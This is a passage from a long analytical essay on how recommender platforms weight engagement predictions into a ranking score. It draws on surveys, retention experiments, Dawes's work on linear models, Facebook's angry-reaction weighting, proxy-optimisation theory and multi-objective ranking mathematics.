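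Surveys measure something closer to user utility, but few people answer them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that people answer less than 2% of these questionnaires, which gives fewer than 100 answers per million views. Their system learns from the answers in a separate part of the model so that the far more plentiful behavioural data doesn't outweigh them.

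Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". Li and colleagues tested the question and found that satisfied viewers engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers less. This agreement with behaviour gives some support to the answers, but it can't show that they add information that behaviour doesn't provide, which is the reason for asking. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who leave before then are never asked.

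Five of the seven platforms at the workshop trained predictive models on surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Even if those answers measured value perfectly, such predictions would account for only 4% of the variance in value. They could still improve a ranking, but a formula that weighted them correctly would also give substantial weight to other evidence.

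Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows that a platform's assumptions about users' interests can be far from what users report. Meta asked people how well a video matched their interests and adjusted the results for who was asked and who replied. Its earlier rules for identifying a user's interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches were wrong according to users.

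Survey answers also depend on the question. Workshop participants reported getting different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which explains why YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" but only one negative option. Some companies choose the wording whose answers best match their existing measures of quality or misinformation, so a score trained on those answers partly estimates the company's aims.

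Asking users about the service as a whole would be closer to asking for their considered judgement, but ranking changes rarely change the answers enough for an experiment to detect. When Facebook moved to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Effects on broader measures such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations.

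### Retention as the target

Retention is easier to record, but it is hard to tell which posts caused it. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few sets of weights. Estimates from ordinary logs are more precise, but unmeasured differences between people can bias them, as with DCEO.

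A short experiment can give a weight the wrong sign. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have concluded that quality deserved a negative weight.

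Some companies therefore use a quicker signal in place of long-term retention. Pinterest used people's return visits to content they had saved, which are more common than long clicks or shares (*Save, Revisit, Retain*, 2025). Ranking with this signal improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users.

Meta tried asking users directly. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Unlike Kuaishou's question, this one could appear whether the user had watched the video or skipped it. They compared it with two other surveys, each with tens of thousands of answers, by adding the answers to a model that predicted whether the user would come back the next day:

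| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus intent to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. If the target were next-day retention, there would therefore be little reason to include the "worth your time" question in the score, even though it seems much closer to user utility.

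The large gain for intent to return may partly reflect differences between people. Someone who opens the app every day might say they are likely to return after almost any video, but ranking requires identifying which videos would make them more likely to return. The model included each user's past activity, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

In a 14-day live test, Meta promoted videos with a high predicted intent to return and demoted those with a low one. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that next-day predictions and a two-week test don't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

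### Engagement scores and what people say they want

If engagement were good evidence of value, people should clearly prefer the posts that an engagement ranking selects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

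People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed also contained 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

The gap between political and other tweets is a problem for any formula with one set of weights. A reply to a friend's holiday photo and a reply to a politician may indicate very different things, and a single weight averages over them. In 2021, Facebook removed any boost for predicted comments or shares from its ranking of political posts. Two platforms at the workshop also said they modified their rankings for political and health content.

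Milli, Carroll and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's tweets by their answers. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. This shows that what is good for users can differ from what is good for public debate. It isn't evidence that the answers measured utility poorly, because people may endorse such a feed on reflection. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected by the engagement ranking, so a feed with thousands of candidates might look quite different.

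In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a better feed by choosing news posts for an imaginary user. The participants considered their feeds more satisfying and of higher quality than one that maximised engagement. They balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, so they still placed some value on engagement. But the researchers had excluded anyone whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, and people may make more high-minded choices for an imaginary person than for themselves.

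*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American X users' feeds with their personal values in autumn 2024. Participants stated how important they found 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model identified the values that posts expressed. The posts available from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of +0.30, but the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with participants' own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight positive match for Republicans.

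The types of engagement differed too:

| Behaviour | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts to argue with them, which would explain why replies were such poor evidence of agreement. Yet a reply had 27 times the weight of a like in the 2023 formula and still had ten times as much in August 2026. On these figures, replies seem to need much less weight relative to likes, and perhaps a negative weight for some users.

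However, the evidence on replies is thin. The engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues also measured whether posts expressed the values people hold, but someone may be glad to have read a post that expresses opposite values. To set the weight on replies, X would need to know how users judge the individual posts they reply to, compared with other posts that have the same predicted likes and reposts.

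## How well a straight-line score approximates a curved utility

A reply may be a good sign on one kind of post and a bad sign on another, and the tenth minute of a video may be worth less to the user than the first. A fixed weight counts every reply the same and every minute the same. This may do little harm, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and psychologists have found that simple sums predict surprisingly well even when their weights are wrong.

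### Small steps along a curve

Suppose that watching m minutes of a video is worth √m to the user. The slope of this curve is 1/(2√m), so utility rises by 0.25 per extra minute at 4 minutes but by only 0.10 per extra minute at 25. A straight line that touches the curve at 4 minutes uses the slope there as its weight:

√m ≈ 2 + 0.25·(m − 4)

At 5 minutes the line gives 2.25 instead of the true utility of 2.236. At 6 minutes it gives 2.5 instead of 2.449, so doubling the distance from 4 minutes makes the error almost four times as large. At 25 minutes it gives 7.25 instead of 5.

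The general formula for a smooth utility U near a point a is

U(x) = U(a) + U′(a)·(x − a) + ½·U″(c)·(x − a)²

where U′ is the slope, U″ is the curvature (how fast the slope changes) and c is some point between a and x. The last term is the error of the straight line. It grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance.

With several outcomes, the line becomes a weighted sum:

U(x) ≈ U(a) + w1·(x1 − a1) + ... + wn·(xn − an)

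Near a point a, utility is approximately a constant plus a weighted sum of the outcomes, where each weight is the slope of utility with respect to that outcome at a. At a distance d from a, the error is at most ½·M·d², where M is the greatest curvature in any direction between the two points. The constant is the same for every item and doesn't affect the order, so near a, ranking by the weighted sum is almost the same as ranking by utility.

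The approximation can fail when candidates are far apart. Suppose a user's utility is √m + 10s, where m is the minutes watched and s is the chance of a share, and the watch time of each video is certain. The table shows how four videos rank with a weight of 10 on shares and each of two weights on minutes.

| Video | Minutes | P(share) | True utility | Score at 0.25 per minute | Score at 0.10 per minute |
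|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 3.0 |
| B | 16 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

No single weight ranks A, B, C and D correctly, because B ranks above A only if the weight is below 0.167, and C ranks above D only if it is above 0.233. The weight of 0.25, which suits short videos, therefore puts A above B, and the weight of 0.10, which suits long videos, puts D above C. Replacing the minutes with their square root would rank all four correctly.

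A straight line approximates utility better when outcomes are rare, because the error depends on the absolute difference between predictions, not their ratio. Users in the KuaiRand dataset shared 0.09% of videos, so even a video with ten times the average chance of a share is within one percentage point of zero. In the earlier example, where a like alone is worth 1 and a share is worth 2, expected utility is x + 2y − x·y if liking and sharing are independent. The slope for shares is 2 − x, which falls only from 2 to 1.9 as the chance of a like rises from 0 to 10%, so a fixed weight is nearly right over that range. Predictions for clicks, which averaged 38% in the same data, and for watch time cover much more of their scales, so a fixed weight can be less accurate for them.

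### A company's metrics and a user's candidates

Cunningham argues for local linearity, but he applies it to a company's preferences over its metrics. A company that adjusts its ranking faces a Pareto frontier, the set of achievable combinations of outcome totals where it can't raise one total without lowering another. If the best point lies in the middle of that frontier, then either the frontier or the company's preferences must be curved.

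He thinks the curvature is in the frontier. Ranking changes typically move metrics by single-digit percentages. He says the frontier shows significant diminishing returns over that range but, as far as he can tell, the value to the company does not. Companies often set specific goals and "guardrails" for their metrics, as though their preferences were curved. But he points out that these are always flexible, and that companies often justify them as a way to give teams incentives.

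This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and arithmetic supports it for small changes. If a company valued a metric by its square root, a straight-line approximation would overstate the value gained from a 3% increase by less than 1%.

The candidates for one user's feed differ by far more than 3%. In the earlier example with three posts, the lurid headline had four times the repair guide's chance of a click and thirty times the photo's chance of a report. For the user who values a video at √m, the tangent line at 4 minutes overstates the gain from moving to a 25-minute video by 75%. A metric such as daily watch time averages over many requests, so it can stay within a few percent of its old value however much the posts in each feed differ. A company's preferences could therefore be almost perfectly linear in its metrics even if no user's utility were close to linear across the posts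 in a feed.

### Sums with the wrong weights

The psychological evidence doesn't depend on candidates being close together. It began with studies comparing experts with formulas. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 such studies of clinicians in a 1954 book, and that statistical predictions did at least as well as the clinicians' judgements in every one.

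Yntema and Torgerson (1961), in *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, were interested in how a person could tell a computer how to make decisions and then leave it to make them. In one experiment they drew ellipses and gave each a value based on its size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k):

value = i·j + j·k + i·k

People estimated the value of each ellipse and learned its true value after every trial. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. Adding the three measurements with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97.

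A plain sum came close to reproducing the order even though the formula is made up entirely of interactions. The trade-off rate between size and eccentricity is (j + k)/(i + k), which depends on greyness, so this value fails Debreu's condition. That means even a sum with a separate curve for each measurement couldn't reproduce the order exactly.

In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried random weights on data from the ellipse experiment and four other studies. They divided each predictor by its standard deviation to put all the predictors on a common scale. They then gave each one a random weight, fixing only the sign so that a higher value always counted in the direction they expected. They built 10,000 such formulas for each dataset.

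Two of the datasets used ten predictors, such as test scores and peer ratings, to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at Illinois. Another used eleven scores from a personality test to predict a later diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients. The last used test scores, college grades and the college's selectivity to predict how Oregon's faculty would rate 111 graduate students. The table gives the correlations between predictions and results reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979).

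| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

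Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every study. Equal weights beat weights fitted to the data in three of the four studies that compared them. Dawes and Corrigan also built a formula from each judge's ratings to capture how that judge weighed the evidence. On average, random weights did about as well as those formulas, so the judges' sense of how much each predictor mattered added little to knowing whether it was positively or negatively related to the outcome.

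Dawes attributes the success of these sums mainly to predictors that were *conditionally monotone*, meaning that a higher value on one went with a higher result whatever the values of the others. Measurement error also makes a straight line a better approximation. Suppose something is valuable only if it passes a cut-off on each of two measurements. The true boundary between good and bad cases has a sharp corner, but the more error the measurements contain, the closer the best boundary comes to a straight line. This suggests that a platform loses less by using a weighted sum when its predictions are poor than when they are accurate.

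Small mistakes in the weights also tend to matter little. If x and y are uncorrelated and have equal spread, then x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are swapped.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) considered k independent predictors, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose best weights were uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. He concluded that replacing every weight with 0.5 would lose less than k/96 of the target's variance on average. The correct figure is k/48, because his integral leaves out the density of the weights. Replacing a best weight of β with 0.5 loses (β − 0.5)², which averages 1/48 over that range. With three predictors, equal weights therefore lose about 6% of the variance instead of 3%, which is still modest compared with the 81% that the best weights would explain on average.

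### From admissions offices to feeds

The equal weights in these results applied to predictors with equal spreads, so the results don't justify giving every outcome in a feed the same weight. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add raw test scores to raw grade averages. The equivalent of equal weights for a feed is to weight each prediction in inverse proportion to its spread, so that clicks and shares have equal influence. This might produce a reasonable ranking even if engineers don't know exactly how much a share is worth.

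The engineer would still have to know whether each outcome should count for or against an item. The psychologists usually knew the direction of their predictors, since higher test scores rarely point to worse students. The direction is much less certain for replies, given that Epstein and colleagues found almost no correlation between what X users replied to and their values. Wainer advises discarding any predictor whose direction is unclear, which might mean leaving replies out of the sum.

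Equal weights also benefited from small samples in those studies, an advantage they would lose on most platforms. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal ones, and the studies of grades had nine per predictor. With 861 patients and eleven scores, fitted weights did clearly better. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a blog post about a later paper in the same tradition, describes the effect as an ordinary trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights aren't estimated from the data, so they can't pick up its noise, and they do well on small, noisy datasets even if they are somewhat wrong.

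Platforms have billions of clicks, so they don't need that protection when they predict behaviour. But they have far fewer survey answers and only a handful of long experiments on retention, and equal weights might well beat fitted ones when data is that limited.

### What a high correlation hides

In 1974, Denver's officials couldn't agree on how to weigh the merits of new police ammunition. Researchers gave equal weight to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three, and the city adopted it. Dawes presents this as a success for simple sums, but he adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting rule would have chosen one of those eight, and the weights only determined which one.

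Comparisons in which one option is better on everything are easy for any sum with positive weights, and they can produce a high correlation on their own. Take U = x·y, where x and y are independent and equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The covariance of x + y with U is 1/12, and their variances are 1/6 and 7/144, so the correlation is

(1/12) / √(1/6 × 7/144) ≈ 0.93

The sum ranks an item at (1, 0.5) above one at (0.74, 0.74), by 1.50 to 1.48, but the first item's utility is 0.50 and the second's is 0.55. Both items are in the top 14% by sum. A feed shows only the top of its list, so ranking mistakes there hurt users more than mistakes among items they will never see.

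Remus and Jenicke raised a similar objection in the 1970s. They argued that correlation was the wrong test of these formulas because it ignored how serious particular errors are, such as turning away a qualified student. Dawes replied that a graduate school has to pick the best few from many applicants, and that correlation is clearly the right measure because it "reflects ranks so well". But that correlation is measured over the whole list, and it can be much lower among items with similar sums. Among items with x + y between 1.475 and 1.525, the correlation between the sum and the product is only about 0.54.

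How much users lose depends on the candidates. The sum works well when many items have both x and y close to 1, because there the product rises about equally fast with either one. It works much worse when candidates are high on one and low on the other. For example, it ranks an item at (0.9, 0.05) above one at (0.4, 0.4), with sums of 0.95 and 0.80, although their utilities are 0.045 and 0.16. Such lopsided candidates may be common in a feed, where most predictions are small and a few are large.

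Selecting items by their sum also makes the remaining ones more lopsided. Although x and y are independent across all items, their correlation is −0.5 among those with a sum above 1.5, because an item low on one can pass that threshold only by being high on the other. Dawes mentions the same problem in studies of students already admitted to a university.

The errors can be worse when an outcome changes direction. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, invented clinical ratings based on two tests, one scored from 1 to 8 and the other from 1 to 3:

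rating = 30 + (first − 6)·(4 − second)

A higher score on the second test raises the rating when the first score is below 6 and lowers it when the first score is above 6. The best-fitting weighted sum still has a correlation of 0.930 with the ratings. It gives the second test a positive weight because a higher score on that test raises the rating in most cases. As a result, it ranks (8, 3) first, although the rating of that combination is 32, and it ranks the combination with the highest rating, (8, 1) at 36, fourth.

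Birnbaum also fitted a product of powers to the same ratings and got a correlation of only 0.899, even though the data are exactly multiplicative. That method assumes that each scale has its zero in the right place, and these scales don't. A platform that compared formulas by their correlation with survey answers could reject the right kind of formula. A high correlation for a linear formula also wouldn't show that its users' utility was linear. Dawes himself called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" in 1972 because almost any data fit them.

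### Facebook's angry reaction

Ranking by a score can also change how well the score approximates utility. Engineers can test a weight on posts people already see, but the new ranking promotes posts with unusually high predictions, and the predicted outcome may mean something different for those posts. Facebook's weight on emoji reactions shows how this can happen.

In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reasonably argued in Facebook's defence that people choose these reactions less often than the default like, so they are a stronger sign of interest. But Facebook's own researchers soon saw a risk, and one staff member warned that the change could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let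 in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

Internal research in 2018 found that posts with large numbers of angry reactions were more likely to contain political misinformation, toxic political content and anti-vaccine claims, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like, so for anyone who followed his advice, the weight on that reaction should have been negative. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that staff proposed lowering the weight of reactions in 2019 but dropped the idea at the last moment. Facebook cut it to 1.5 times that of a like in 2020 and eventually gave the angry reaction no weight at all. Company data scientists found that users then got less misinformation,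 "disturbing" content and graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

The Cato Institute objects that anger was never the main factor in the formula. People used "love", which had the same weight, 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but if angry reactions cluster on a few posts, the weight will put those posts at the top while barely affecting most of the feed.

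Facebook's demotions of harmful posts also failed when a post's score was very high. When Facebook judged a post to be harmful, it could cut the post's score in half, which moves a post down only if some other candidate scores more than half as much. Most posts dropped far down the feed, but a few had scores of up to a billion and stayed at the top even after halving. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Other parts of the formula could inflate a score too. Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, until it capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

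The leaked findings describe what people saw, not whether they were better off. The surveys come closer to measuring that, because they showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. The surveys and the earlier Facebook analysis of posts with very high reach suggest that the relationship between reactions and value bends near the top, where a straight line fitted to ordinary posts would be most misleading.

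### When the score leaves something out

A weighted sum can fail even if utility is linear and every weight is correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a score that omits some of what people care about. In their model, utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. An optimiser keeps changing the world to increase a *proxy*, a score that includes only some of the attributes.

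Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for limits on attention and space. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and quality. Quality and diversity are both costly to measure, and well-being is far harder. Suppose the feed starts with 2 each for revenue and quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, and that optimisation keeps each pair equal:

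| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value, while the proxy improves throughout. A company that checked its results only early on would find that the feed improved as the proxy score rose.

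The paper's first theorem explains the zeros in the last row. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an included attribute, so the proxy could increase further.

This isn't always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. For every level of utility, however low, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, which means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays up. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or lower, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Without the condition, some incomplete proxy can be optimised along a path that avoids the loss. A linear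 utility with a linear limit on resources doesn't meet the condition. In the feed example, the curvature comes from the limit, which makes each further gain in revenue reduce diversity more than the last.

The conference that accepted the work, NeurIPS, published its reviews, and the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. For a feed, that concern is reasonable. A ranking can only choose among existing posts, so one request can't drive diversity or well-being down without limit. The theorem is more relevant to years of optimisation, in which a company retrains its models and redesigns its product, and creators change what they make. (Political parties in Europe told researchers that Facebook's 2018 change had pushed them towards more negative messages, according to leaked documents quoted by Milli and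 colleagues.)

### Updating the weights

A platform can change its weights over time. If the platform in the example gave diversity and well-being a weight of 1 each at the halfway stage, the feed would stay at its best point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who regularly updates the proxy to suit the current state of the world can gain from the optimisation, at least in theory. The local argument applies here too. A straight line fits a curve badly over a long distance, but a platform could take a short step, measure the slopes where it ends up, and use them as the weights for its next step.

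This works only if the system changes slowly enough for people to notice a problem before it goes much further. A NeurIPS reviewer listed an agent that "moves slowly enough for the interaction to work" among the paper's remedies. Facebook didn't catch the problem with its reactions in time. Staff warned about them early and research supported the warning in 2018, but Facebook didn't lower the weight until 2020. Meanwhile, the app ranked posts anew every time someone opened it. Effects on retention can take months or years to appear, so a platform that waits for them will make many more changes before it knows the result of the first.

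Someone also has to measure what the formula left out. In the example, the designers omitted community well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, and updating the other weights more often wouldn't make it easier to measure. At most, they could notice that something was going wrong and stop.

The data for new weights come mostly from posts that ranked highly under the old ones. Cunningham points out that if a ranking penalises low-quality posts, the ones that still get through tend to be highly engaging. Engagement and quality can then be negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are uncorrelated among all available posts. A regression that includes both can allow for this if their relationship to value is linear and the ranking used no other information about value. If the relationship is curved, the regression finds the best straight line for posts that ranked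 highly under the old formula, and that line may be wrong for the posts a new formula would bring up. To learn about those posts, a platform has to show some of them, perhaps by placing a few at random in people's feeds, even though many will be worse than the posts they replace.

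## Trade-offs between totals across many requests

Companies usually judge new weights by their effect on *totals*, the amounts of each outcome added or averaged over many requests. Adding up the scores of all the posts shown gives

sum of scores = w1·(total of o1) + w2·(total of o2) + ... + wn·(total of on)

Filling every feed with its highest-scoring posts therefore maximizes this weighted sum of totals, provided that the predictions are accurate and that showing one post doesn't change what users do with another.

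### What positive weights can reach

One combination of totals *dominates* another if it has at least as much of every outcome and more of at least one. The Pareto frontier from the previous section contains every achievable combination that no other dominates. (For reports and other unwanted outcomes, the total to raise is the number avoided.)

If every weight is positive, the combination with the highest weighted sum is on the frontier, because any combination that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum.

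But some points on the frontier may not have the highest weighted sum for any weights. Suppose a platform can rank a feed in only three ways:

| Ranking | Clicks per request | Shares per request |
|---|---|---|
| Click-heavy | 10 | 1 |
| Share-heavy | 1 | 10 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |

None of the three rankings dominates another, so all are on the frontier. With weights w1 on clicks and w2 on shares, the click-heavy ranking scores 10w1 + w2 and the share-heavy ranking scores w1 + 10w2. These two scores average 5.5(w1 + w2), while the balanced ranking scores 5(w1 + w2), so at least one of the two beats the balanced ranking whatever the weights.

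Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, use geometry to explain why weighted sums can miss some trade-offs. Weighted sums reach every part of the frontier only if it bulges outwards, and the balanced ranking sits in a dent. The paper also explains why evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced results, even when the frontier has no dents. The weights correspond to the frontier's slope, which can change quickly in one part and hardly at all in another.

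For example, suppose the frontier is C = 10·(1 − (S/10)⁴), where C is total clicks and S is total shares. With a weight of 1 on clicks, the best totals for five weights on shares are:

| Weight on shares | Shares | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

A team that tested only these weights would see no results between 0 and 6.3 shares. To get 2 shares, it would need a weight of 0.032.

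Geoffrion (1967) proves in the first theorem of *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* that maximising a sum with positive weights always gives a point on the frontier where exchanges between outcomes are limited. With two outcomes, the limit is the ratio of their weights. If a share has 20 times the weight of a click, no achievable alternative gains more than 20 clicks for each share it loses.

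The second theorem covers the reverse direction. If any blend of two options is also an option, and a blend produces at least the average of what the two options produce, then every point with limited exchanges is best for some set of positive weights. The point with 0 shares and 10 clicks on the curve above doesn't qualify, because adding 0.1 shares there loses only a ten-millionth of a click, and smaller steps lose even less per share gained. Few people would want that point, which is best only when shares have a weight of zero.

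### Alternating between rankings

A platform handles many requests, so it can use the click-heavy ranking for half of them and the share-heavy ranking for the rest. This averages 5.5 clicks and 5.5 shares per request, which is better on both counts than always using the balanced ranking. With a thousand requests, the platform can choose any mix from all click-heavy to all share-heavy. Switching one request from click-heavy to share-heavy lowers average clicks by 0.009 and raises average shares by 0.009, so the frontier of averages no longer has a dent.

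*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the general result for systems that make a series of decisions. If the system may choose at random between strategies, it can reach every point on the frontier by mixing strategies that are each best for some set of weights. If it may not choose at random, the frontier can contain points that no set of weights would select. The survey gives medical treatment as a case where choosing at random might be inappropriate.

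A fixed weighted sum doesn't produce the right mixture by itself. With equal weights, the click-heavy and share-heavy rankings tie at 11. Raising the weight on clicks slightly would make every feed click-heavy, and lowering it slightly would make every feed share-heavy. Real requests differ, so they wouldn't all switch at the same weight, but a small change in weight can still shift the totals sharply if many requests are close to switching. To keep a particular mixture in the example, the platform has to alternate between two sets of weights or decide how to break ties.

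### The utility of averages and the average of utilities

Every feed in that mixture is still lopsided, which matters if each user needs some of both outcomes but not if the company cares only about its totals.

Suppose the utility of a combination is its clicks multiplied by its shares. The balanced ranking has a utility of 25. Alternating averages 5.5 clicks and 5.5 shares, which gives a utility of 30.25, but each request has a utility of only 10. Alternating is therefore better than the balanced ranking if utility is calculated from the average clicks and shares, but much worse if it is calculated for each request and then averaged.

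Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who study systems that learn by trial and error to pursue several goals, have separate names for the two measures:

- The *scalarised expected return* is the utility of the average totals, U(average of totals).
- The *expected scalarised return* is the average of the utilities, average of U(totals).

For a linear utility, the utility of the averages equals the average of the utilities, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Roijers and colleagues suggest using the utility of the averages when results accumulate for the same person, and the average of the utilities when each run serves a different person. For example, a patient who will have only one course of treatment cares little about the average patient's outcome.

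For a feed, the choice depends on how the platform alternates between the two rankings. Suppose everyone opens the app ten times a day. If the platform alternates from one request to the next for each person, everyone gets 55 clicks and 55 shares. If it always gives half of its users the click-heavy ranking and the other half the share-heavy one, the first half get 100 clicks and 10 shares each, and the second half get the reverse. If a person's utility is their daily clicks multiplied by their daily shares, it is 3,025 for each person in the first arrangement and 1,000 in the second. The company's total clicks and shares are the same in both, so the difference wouldn't show up on a dashboard of those totals.

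A platform can do better still by considering what a user has already received. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which utility is the smaller of two totals and the next step adds either (4, 4) or (0, 5). The better option depends on the user's current totals, so a rule that ignores the user's history cannot choose correctly in every case. Someone who already has (3, 3) should get (4, 4), which brings both totals to 7. Someone who has (5, 0) should get (0, 5), which brings both totals to 5, whereas (4, 4) would leave the second total at 4.

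The period over which utility applies is uncertain, and there may be more than one. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use the example of a company assigning staff to work with toxic substances. A large dose can harm someone within a day, smaller doses can add up over a month, and low average exposure can cause damage over years. A schedule that is best for one period may not be best for the others, and they argue that a responsible employer should consider all of them. A feed may have the same problem. One post can upset somebody, and an evening of mildly irritating posts can be unpleasant even if no single post is.

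### Finding the weights for one request

*Ranking with Multiple Objectives* (Devanur and Gopi, 2024) shows that when utility applies to each request separately, the platform can nearly always keep sorting by a weighted sum instead of searching through every possible order of the posts. The weights must be allowed to differ between requests.

In their model, each candidate has two predictions, a and b, and each position in the list has a factor that gets smaller further down, because fewer people look there. The list's total A is the sum of each candidate's a multiplied by the factor for its position, and B is the same sum for b. The goal is to maximise a utility f(A, B) that rises with both totals and is *concave*. This means that the average of two (A, B) pairs has a utility at least as high as the average of their utilities, so f tends to favour a balance between the totals.

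The method relies on the slopes of f at the best achievable totals, (A*, B*). Let p be the slope for A and q the slope for B. Since f is concave, it never rises above the flat surface that touches it at that point:

f(A, B) ≤ f(A*, B*) + p·(A − A*) + q·(B − B*)

If the ranking with totals (A*, B*) has the highest value of p·A + q·B, it also has the highest utility. Sorting the candidates by p·a + q·b maximizes p·A + q·B, because it puts the largest scores in the positions with the largest factors. The right weights p and q are therefore the slopes of the utility at the optimum.

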